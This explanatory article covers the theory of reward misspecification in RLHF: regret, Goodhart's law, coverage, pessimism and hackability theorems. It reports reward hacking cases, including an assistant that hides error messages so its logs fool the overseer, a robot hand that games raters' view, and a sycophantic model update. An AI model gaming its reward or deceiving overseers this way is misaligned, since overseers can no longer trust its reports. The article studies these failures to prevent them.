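# Unbounded regret from optimizing a misspecified learned reward

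## What are true utility, proxy reward and regret?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system so that it tends to earn more reward. This works well when a program can compute the right number, such as the score in a video game, but nobody can write a program that computes how helpful a piece of advice is. So developers often collect human judgments of the system's behavior, fit a model to those judgments, and use the model's output as the reward. A learned reward always contains some error, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes to insufficient data, human biases and other factors.

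The method is widely used. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one stage in training current language models, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), xAI trained Grok 4.20 partly by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". A system that gets very good at maximizing a slightly wrong reward may do badly at what people want, and some theorems put no limit on how badly. Those theorems measure the damage in different ways and are easy to confuse.

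### An assistant and its overseer

Suppose an office uses an AI assistant to install and maintain the software on its computers. An employee, the overseer, reads logs of the assistant's work in pairs and marks the log in each pair that she approves of more. A reward model learns to predict her approval, and training pushes the assistant toward work that the reward model scores highly.

The assistant's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the state of the machines plus whatever the users have asked for, and an action is the next command. Running the policy produces a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of situations and actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard definition of a trajectory's return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for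 less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the trajectories π can produce, weighted by their probabilities.

Two different rewards can go into that formula. If the rewards measure what the people in the office want, J(π) is the policy's true utility. It covers working software and intact files, but also things nobody thought to mention, such as not reading the staff's private mail. The office has no way to compute true utility. The training procedure can compute only a proxy reward, in this case the reward model's score. A proxy may differ from true utility harmlessly (adding 5 to every trajectory's return changes no decision). It is misspecified when the difference can change which behavior scores best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this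 condition as a failure to preserve the preference ordering that the true objective induces.

Regret is the true utility of the best available policy minus that of the policy chosen:

Regret(π) = max J(π′) − J(π), with the maximum over all available policies π′ and J computed from the true reward.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define regret this way for agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the best policy for the office is worth 10 and the base policy, which the assistant had before anyone optimized it against the reward model, is worth 4. If training yields a policy worth 3, the regret is 7, although the office has lost only 1 compared with keeping the base policy. A large regret can therefore mean that things got much worse, or that they stayed the same while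 something much better was possible.

### How a reward is learned, and where the errors come from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which clip was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers, adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice. If the reward function gives the first clip a total of R₁ and the second R₂, the probability under this model that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)). Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that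 one beats the other. Language-model developers use the same method with pairs of written responses.

Under ideal conditions, this procedure would make no error that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem that shows this. If the overseer sees everything, chooses exactly as the formula describes, and answers every possible comparison often enough to reveal her choice probabilities, then her choices determine the return of every trajectory up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In practice, each condition fails, and each failure is a source of error.

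The first is too little data. The office's overseer compares perhaps a few thousand logs, and the reward model has to extrapolate to every sequence of commands that appears in none of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists limited budgets among the method's fundamental problems, since money spent on long conversations or careful raters can't go toward more comparisons. The extrapolations matter more as optimization gets stronger, because strong optimization moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, as Wang and colleagues point out. Collecting new comparisons while the policy trains helps. Christiano and colleagues found that it kept their policies from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

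Overseers also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer. Systematic errors are harder to handle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident but wrong answer. A reward model fitted to such ratings will learn to give confident answers higher rewards. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Uneven attention causes a subtler problem. A near-even split between two logs can mean that they are about equally good or that the overseer barely looked, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when attention varies from one comparison to the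 next, there may be no single reward function that fits the choices.

Finally, the overseer cannot see everything. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs graphics drivers and can send error messages where nobody will read them, so that the log of a failed installation looks clean. If the overseer takes a clean log as a good sign, she prefers it to a log that shows an error, and the assistant learns to hide errors. More comparisons would not help, because even with unlimited data the reward model would still learn only how good the work looks to her. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case in simulation, in which a robotic hand trained on ratings of flat images learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of toward the object it was supposed to grasp.

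People often sum this up as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Kwa and colleagues credit that version to Strathern in 1997; Lambert credits it to Hoskin in 1996.) A well-known recent example is the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would endorse nearly anything a user told it. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. Goodhart's law doesn't specify when a measure will fail or whether it will become slightly less informative or completely misleading.

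### Copying the overseer or maximizing her approval

The assistant could use the office's overseer in two ways. It could imitate her, estimating at each step what she would type if she were at the keyboard and typing that, which makes her the demonstrator. Or it could maximize her approval, estimating how highly she would rate each available command and choosing the one with the highest expected rating. *Approval directed agents*, an essay from Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, is about the second procedure.

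Imitating the overseer and seeking her approval lead to different behavior whenever she would approve of something she would not do. For example, she may never have thought of hiding an error message. A good copy of her would then hide errors about as rarely as she does, but a system that searches for the best-rated command will find the trick if it gets a better rating. The same search makes approval attractive, because it can also find a better way to install the drivers that she would recognize as better but would never have come up with. Christiano and colleagues chose to learn from comparisons partly because people cannot demonstrate some of the behavior they want, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

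How dangerous the search is depends on what errors the ratings contain. The Arbital essay argues that approval fails gracefully, because an apathetic overseer who rates superficially gets a half-hearted assistant, and somebody soon notices. That seems right if the ratings are sloppy throughout. It is less convincing if they are mostly good but far too high for a few odd actions, because a maximizer picks exactly those actions. The essay concedes that an agent maximizing approval might find and take actions the overseer has misjudged.

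*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, regardless of how the system brought them about, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves. Imitation is deontological in this sense. Approval can be either, depending on whether the overseer rates each command or the state of the computers at the end of the day.

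### Two measurements

Several of the results depend on how far a policy has moved from the base policy and on how often extreme errors occur.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q, by averaging the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the two are identical, and it is measured in nats or bits, depending on the base of the logarithm.

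A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary.

### Three claims about loss

"Optimizing a bad proxy can be arbitrarily costly" has at least three meanings. The office example, where the base policy scores 4 and the best available policy scores 10, helps to separate them.

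On one reading, enough optimization of the proxy pushes true utility below any given number. In the office example, it falls from 4 to −100 and then to −10,000. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result of this type for proxies that leave out something people care about. When true utility falls this way, regret also grows without limit, because the best policy is still worth at least 10.

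Regret can also grow without limit while true utility stays the same. Suppose the true utility of the assistant's policy stays at 4 however much freedom the developers give it to optimize, while the same freedom would have let a system with the correct reward reach 10, then 100, then 1,000. Regret then climbs from 6 to 996. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed errors, the proxy reward can go to infinity while true utility ends up no higher than that of the base policy, the policy before optimization. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a misleading name if it suggests a disaster.

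The weakest reading is only about how the proxy and the true reward rank policies. Skalse and colleagues call the two hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy and lowers true utility. The drop can be any size, so a fall from 4 to 3.99 qualifies. So does a fall from 9 to 8, even when both policies are far better than the base policy. Proving that true utility falls without limit as the proxy rises also proves hackability, but the converse doesn't hold.

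Terms in the literature do not match these distinctions. "Reward hacking" can mean the change in ranking that Skalse and colleagues describe, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the term only for an optimized policy whose true reward is lower than that of a fixed reference policy. If the base policy is the reference, the fall from 9 to 8 is reward hacking under the first definition but not the second.

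### If utility has a floor and a ceiling

The first two claims require a true utility without bounds. Utility can fall without limit only if it has no lower bound, and regret can grow without limit while utility stays constant only if utility has no upper bound. Many models set both bounds. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true reward of any outcome lies between −1 and 1, so regret can never exceed 2. With a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, neither return nor regret can exceed 100. Everitt and colleagues also keep each reward between 0 and 1 but add them up without discounting, so regret can grow with the length of the run. That growth means little by itself, because even a policy that loses only a hundredth of a point at every step has regret that grows this way.

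In a bounded model, "unbounded" loss can only mean a result close to the worst possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about how the observed reward relates to the true one, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have. Marklund and colleagues instead set a threshold and call performance below it catastrophic. The definition of hackability still applies unchanged, because it depends only on how policies are ordered.

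The limits apply to proxies too. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its reward cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. A lower bound on utility also offers little reassurance, because the units are arbitrary. A modeler who sets the worst outcome at −1 may be using that number for the loss of everything people care about.

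## Does a reward model with small average error keep regret small?

A developer who trains a reward model can estimate how wrong it is, and it would be convenient if a small error meant a small regret. Sometimes it does. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy, as before, and Ĵ(π) the expected return that the proxy gives it. Suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every policy. If π* is the best policy by the true reward and π̂ the best by the proxy, then

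J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the assumption about ε, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest proxy return. So regret is at most 2ε. If the office's reward model estimates every policy's return to within half a point, the policy that maximizes the model's estimate has a regret of at most one point.

The ε here applies to whole returns. If the reward at each step can be off by up to δ, the returns can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on regret becomes 200δ.

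### One overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a finer version of this limit, which treats errors in the two directions separately:

Regret(π̂) ≤ min over π of { [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] } + max over π of [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the proxy doesn't badly underestimate. The maximum is the proxy's largest overestimate of any policy.

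The proof uses the fact that, for any policy π, the regret of π̂ equals [J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]. The second term is never positive because π̂ maximizes the proxy. The third is the overestimate for π̂, so it can't exceed the largest overestimate. Choosing the π that minimizes the first term gives the theorem. If no error exceeds ε, setting π = π* recovers the 2ε bound.

Underestimates are therefore fairly harmless. A proxy can score 99 out of 100 good policies as worthless and do no damage if it scores the hundredth about right. But a single bad policy ruins the result if it gets the highest score, because the maximizer picks it. A large overestimate alone isn't enough. If the proxy scores a policy worth −1,000 at 0, it overestimates that policy by 1,000, but the maximizer still won't pick it if another policy scores 1. The theorem gives only an upper limit on regret,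 though some cases reach it. If two options are worth 0 and 1, the proxy scores both at 1, and the tie goes to the worthless one, the regret and the limit both equal 1.

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice among 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the other 999 each do so with probability 0.01. The dataset has 10,000 trials of the good action and one trial of each of the others. At least one bad action was almost certainly rewarded on its only trial, giving it a perfect average, while the good action has an average near 0.99. A system that picks the highest average therefore chooses a bad action, for a regret of 0.98. Yet the average error of the estimates, weighted by the number of trials, is only about 0.003.

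They expect something similar in most real tasks because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data provide little information about most of them. This is a plausibility argument rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the optimizer compares all the policies.

### What a small average leaves open

Training a reward model reduces its average error on the training data but doesn't limit its error under every policy. Each outcome contributes its error times its probability to the average, so if the average absolute error is ε, the error on an outcome with probability p can be as large as ε/p.

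Suppose the office's assistant answers questions. Ordinary answers have a utility of 1, and the reward model scores them within 0.01 of that. One peculiar answer, which persuades the user to wipe the company's backups, has a utility of −1,000 but a score of 2. The error on that answer is 1,002, but its probability in the training data is one in a million, so it adds only about 0.001 to the average error, which is at most about 0.011. A system that copied the training data would give the peculiar answer once in a million times, but a system that maximizes the score always gives it, so its regret is 1 − (−1,000) = 1,001.

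Average squared error makes the problem easier to detect, because the peculiar answer alone contributes about 1 to it, while all the other answers together contribute at most 0.0001. But developers have to estimate the average from a sample, and a test set of 10,000 answers has only about a 1% chance of containing the peculiar one. If the test set doesn't include it, the reward model looks nearly perfect by either measure.

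*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this kind of example into theorems. The paper measures a reward model's error as its average absolute difference from the true reward over the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. It rescales regret so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. An "error-regret mismatch" occurs when a reward model has low error but a policy optimal for it has high regret.

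If the training distribution gives every action in every situation some positive probability, a low enough average error keeps regret below any chosen level. However, the error that the paper shows to be sufficient can be extremely small. It shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest situation and action, as the ε/p argument would suggest, and a long answer from a language model can easily have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

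A fixed average error ε does not guarantee small regret. Suppose a bad policy uses only situation-action pairs whose combined training probability is below ε. A reward model can give those pairs the maximum reward and be exactly right about all others. Its average error is then below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it. More or better-chosen training data may not help. If more than 1/ε bad policies share no situation-action pairs, every training distribution must give at least one policy's pairs a combined probability below ε. For an error of 1%, 101 such policies are enough.

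Fluri and colleagues also prove positive and negative results for regularized optimization, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the base policy. A penalty doesn't remove the problem, as the peculiar answer shows. When the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales, a formula that appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The peculiar answer scores about 1 more than the others. With λ = 1, its probability rises to about 3 in a million. With λ = 0.1, it rises to about 2%, which lowers average utility by about 22 points, and with λ = 0.05 it exceeds 99%. A strong enough penalty therefore works here, but the developers can't determine the required strength from the measured error.

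### Coverage

The missing information is how well the training data cover what the optimized policy does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the coverage of a policy π by the average density ratio

C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π,

where π₀ is the base policy, which also supplies the answers for measuring the reward model's error. A low C means good coverage. A policy that behaves like the base policy has C = 1, and one that always gives the peculiar answer has C = 1,000,000.

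If ε² is the average squared error under the base policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average absolute error under π to √(C(π)·ε²). In the example, ε² is about 1, so the limit for the policy that always gives the peculiar answer is about 1,002, which is exactly the reward model's error on that answer.

Huang and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the regret of any method that uses such a reward model. For every C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case in which the method's regret, relative to a policy with coverage C or better, is at least ¼√(C·ε²). With a root-mean-square error ε of 0.1 and C = 400, the bound is 0.5. Rewards in their setting lie between zero and a fixed maximum, so regret is bounded. The result doesn't depend on heavy-tailed errors.

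Some methods do much worse than this. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a really good answer, but also more likely to contain a badly overestimated one. With N = 10, the office loses an average of 0.01 points to the peculiar answer. With N = 1,000 it loses about 1 point, and with N = 1,000,000 about 633. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the regret of best-of-N grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors, within the range that bounded rewards allow. They also give a method that penalizes the average density ratio itself. It matches the best possible regret up to a constant factor if the developers set the strength of the penalty correctly, which requires knowing both the error and the coverage.

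A central question in this literature is which policies the data must cover. All-policy coverage means the data cover everything the learner might choose. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes it as typically necessary for algorithms with no built-in protection against overestimation. Single-policy coverage is far easier to get because the data need to cover only one good policy. The learner then does about as well as that policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning one-step choices from a fixed dataset under a KL penalty. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses an intermediate assumption, requiring coverage only for policies within a given KL divergence of the base policy.

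Pessimism makes single-policy coverage enough. A pessimistic learner subtracts more from estimates that are more uncertain, so it prefers policies that the data support. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would not change their ranking. In the analysis by Buckman and colleagues, subtracting the full uncertainty removes the maximum over all policies from the bound on regret. Only the minimum remains, and one good policy that the data cover well can keep it small. In their example, the 999 actions with a single trial each would get a large deduction, and the learner would choose the good action.

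Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a reward fitted to human comparisons can have small average error and still lead to large regret, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks like √(d/n), but only when the error in each direction is weighted by how much the compared items varied in that direction. For any n above 1, there are cases in which maximizing the fitted reward gives an expected regret of at least 0.1. Maximizing a pessimistic version of the same estimate reduces regret at the √(d/n) rate, given suitable coverage.

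Pessimism is harder to apply to large neural networks because it needs a trustworthy measure of uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute one for neural networks, and that the only fallback with a theoretical justification was to stay close to the policy that generated the data. They also showed that this fallback may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. Another option is to collect more comparisons from the base policy, but this can take a very large number of them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that the number needed can grow with the density ratio between the policy the learner is trying to find and the base policy.

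### Does training find the rare errors?

So far we have assumed that the optimizer maximizes reward perfectly, but real training does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average, but the push on each output is proportional to its current probability, so a one-in-a-million answer gets almost no push, however high its score.

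In a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, suppose the proxy is wrong only about outputs that are improbable enough at the start. Then, for a limited time T, training on the proxy provably leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. An ordinary training run may therefore never reach the maximizer's regret of 1,001.

I would not lean on this very hard, and the formula shows why: "improbable enough" shrinks exponentially as T grows.

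With their constants and the largest errors the model allows, a one-in-a-million answer stays harmless to within 1% until about T = 0.9. Making the answer a thousand times rarer extends that only to about T = 1.6. The real delay may be much longer, since the proof assumes the worst case. But the result applies to slow training and gives no protection against a wide search, such as best-of-N with a very large N.

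Shang and colleagues also find that average measures of reward model quality predict little about the outcome of training. They trained four small language models with 13 different reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy at ranking answers with the resulting gain in true reward. They used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. In their theory, some errors even help, because a low score for a mediocre answer can keep training from getting stuck on it.

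If a few overestimates cause most of the regret, fixing those few may be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, optimize a hand-written reward and ask people to compare the resulting behavior with a reference policy's. Where people disagree with this reward, the method tends to lower the score of the behavior they rejected rather than raise the score of the other. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Unlike a fixed dataset, these comparisons cover the behavior that the optimizer actually found.

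### When the model of the human is wrong

All these results measure error against the true reward, which nobody can observe. Developers can measure only how well the reward model predicts people's choices, and a model that predicts those choices as well as possible can still rank the options wrongly.

One reason is that users have different preferences. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 30% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by 10. The 30% nearly always choose A, and the 70% choose B about 73% of the time, so B wins about 51% of all comparisons. A single reward model fitted to unlimited data therefore scores B higher, and maximizing that score yields an average utility of 0.07, while choosing A would yield 0.30.

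*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility, given unlimited comparisons. If β is the multiplier on utility differences (10 in the example), no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 when each user makes one comparison. For standard training on a fitted reward with a limit on KL divergence, distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it is unbounded if the pairing of answers for comparison is unfavorably correlated. Utilities in the paper's model lie between 0 and 1, so regret stays bounded even when distortion does not. Distortion can be enormous even if the possible benefit is modest, when the learned policy achieves almost none of it.

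Other mistakes in modeling how people choose have similar effects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a four-response example in which people's choices fit no Bradley–Terry reward. By the paper's measure, the choices favor one pair of responses, but the best-fitting reward has a higher average on the other pair. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that when a learner must estimate the hidden state of the world, mistakes in those estimates add a term to the bound on reward error, beyond the error from limited data.

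When a reward is inferred from demonstrations, the effect of a small error in the assumed model of human behavior depends on the error's form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model, in KL divergence, and still lead to an inferred reward very far from the true one. Their construction changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. If the action probabilities instead vary smoothly with the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Even then, a small parameter error does not guarantee small regret because, as they note, some environments greatly amplify small disagreements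 between the learned reward and the true one.

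## Can an imperfect proxy ever be safe to optimize?

A developer who can't make a reward model accurate everywhere might settle for one that is incomplete but never misleading. Such a proxy could ignore some of what people want, as long as no policy change that raised the proxy reward lowered the true reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that if the system may adopt any policy, essentially the only proxies that meet this condition are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally.

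Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. Both policies must be in the set the system may choose from, so whether two rewards are hackable depends on that set. If no such switch exists, the rewards are unhackable. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return, and a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to any other because no switch can change its return. Two rewards are also unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they put the policies in the same order. A useful imperfect proxy would have to be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

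An obvious candidate is a simplification, a proxy that merges some of the distinctions the true reward makes and leaves the rest alone. With J for true returns and Ĵ for proxy returns, the proxy is a simplification if

J(π) < J(π′) implies Ĵ(π) ≤ Ĵ(π′), and J(π) = J(π′) implies Ĵ(π) = Ĵ(π′),

and if at least one pair of policies has equal proxy returns but different true ones.

### The cleaning robot

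Skalse and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has eight policies, and its return is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

Suppose the owner values each room at 1 but asks only for the attic and the bedroom, so that the proxy values are 1, 1 and 0. Any switch that raises this proxy cleans at least one more requested room, which adds at least 1 to the true value, and loses at most the kitchen, which is also worth 1. The true value therefore never falls when the proxy rises, so the proxy is unhackable. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1.

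Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe, depending on how large the differences are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely ask for as many clean rooms as possible, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same request is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the other two rooms raises the count from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5.

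If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts cleaned rooms is a simplification, because all eight policies have different true values and the count only adds ties. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of three equally valuable rooms is not a simplification, because it can rank cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen differently when both are equally good for the owner. That does no harm here, so unhackability allows it, which makes unhackability broader than simplification.

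Both safe requests stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Consider the owner who values all rooms equally but leaves the kitchen out of the request. A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it instead cleans only the attic, on half of all days, the proxy return rises to 0.5 and the true return falls to 0.5. Counting rooms fails in the same way. When the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten raises the average count from 1 to 1.1 but lowers the average value from 2 to 1.15.

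### Why mixing policies creates reversals

Suppose three policies A, B and C have true returns of 1, 0.9 and 0, and proxy returns of 1, 0.2 and 0. The proxy ranks them correctly. But if the system can also flip a coin at the start to choose between A and C, switching from B to the coin flip raises the proxy return from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers the true return from 0.9 to 0.5. This reversal happens because the proxy understates how close B comes to A. It also happens with any other mixture of A and C that chooses A with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9.

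The general proof has the same structure. Assume that the set of policies includes all such mixtures and that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and non-trivial. Then one policy is best by both measures, namely the one with the highest proxy return among those with the highest true utility. Any policy with a higher proxy return would have lower true utility, so switching to it would be a reversal. By the same reasoning, one policy is worst by both measures. Call these policies A and C.

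For any other policy B, some mixture of A and C has the same true return as B. Let α be the probability of A in that mixture, and let β be the probability of A in the mixture that matches B's proxy return. If α and β differ, the mixture that chooses A with probability (α + β)/2 has a higher return than B under one reward and a lower return under the other. Unhackability therefore requires α = β for every policy. The proxy return is then the true return times a positive constant, plus another constant, so the proxy is equivalent to the true reward.

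The result depends on averaging. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, points out that one ordinary function can simplify another without reversing any rankings. For example, a pass mark reduces scores to pass or fail, but a student who passes never has a lower score than one who fails. Averaging over gambles can reverse the ranking. If the pass mark is 50, a student certain to score 49 never passes, while one equally likely to score 50 or 0 passes half the time but averages only 25.

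### From coin flips to stationary policies

Many theorems about reinforcement learning concern stationary policies, which choose each action from the current situation alone. A system that flips a coin at the start to choose between two stationary policies has to remember the result, so it is not stationary itself. Blending the two policies' action probabilities removes the need for memory but can produce different behavior. In a hallway, a robot that picks left or right once and keeps going that way reaches an end, but one that picks again at every step wanders back and forth.

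Visit counts get around this difficulty. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in situation s, with later times counting for less. The expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

summed over all situations and actions, much as a shopping bill adds up prices times quantities. The return is linear in the visit counts, and the visit counts of a coin flip between two policies are the average of theirs. Some stationary policy has exactly those average counts. One can construct it by choosing each action in proportion to its share of the averaged visits to the current situation. In the hallway, this policy picks a direction at random only at the starting point, then goes left anywhere to the left of it and right anywhere to the right. So the mixing argument also works for the set of all stationary policies.

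Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 also covers smaller sets of policies. In an environment with finitely many situations and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two unhackable, non-trivial rewards are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the set.

The proof is geometric. Small changes to the action probabilities let the system move a short distance in every direction in the space of visit counts. Each reward divides those directions into ones that raise it and ones that lower it, with a flat boundary between them. If the two rewards have different boundaries, some direction raises the proxy and lowers true utility. If the boundaries coincide, the rewards point either in opposite directions, which makes them hackable, or in the same direction. Because returns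 are linear, rewards that point in the same direction near one policy rank all policies in the set the same way.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the set of all stationary policies. Corollary 2 applies it to two kinds of sets that a developer might hope would be safer: policies whose return is within some ε of the best, and policies that choose one action in each situation with at least a given probability below 1. The theorem covers these sets because they contain open sets. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* adds that the set of policies sufficiently close to a base policy also contains an open set. Ruling out incompetent or erratic behavior, or staying near the starting point, therefore doesn't produce an unhackable proxy.

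### Finite sets, and a correction

The cleaning robot had safe proxies because it had only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalizes this by showing that, for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first new tie gives a proxy that ranks some policies as equal when the true reward does not, but reverses the order of none.

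*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this proof. With only two policies, a proxy can rank them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, rank them in reverse, which makes it hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial. The promised proxy therefore doesn't exist. The same is true of any number of policies whose visit counts all lie on one line, such as "always left", "always right" and coin flips between them, because a reward that ties two different points on the line ties them all. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not lie on a single line. The path from the true reward to its negative can then go around the trivial rewards, whereas in the single-line case every such path must cross them. The paper calls the oversight minor, and the condition is easy to meet.

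Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let z be the number of independent directions between policies with equal value under the true reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when z ≤ D − 2. For the robot, the list of cleaned rooms serves as the visit counts, so D = 3. When the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, there are no ties, so z = 0 and a simplification exists. When all rooms are worth 1, swapping the attic for the bedroom and swapping the bedroom for the kitchen both leave the value unchanged, so z = 2 and no simplification exists. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3 states this condition with D replaced by the number of independent visit-count vectors, which is one too many. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a simplification exists even for two policies, but giving both policies equal value makes the proxy trivial.

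The positive results for finite sets of policies have little practical value. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that they hold essentially because a small enough change to a reward won't reverse its ranking of any two policies in a finite set. The proxy is then almost identical to the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

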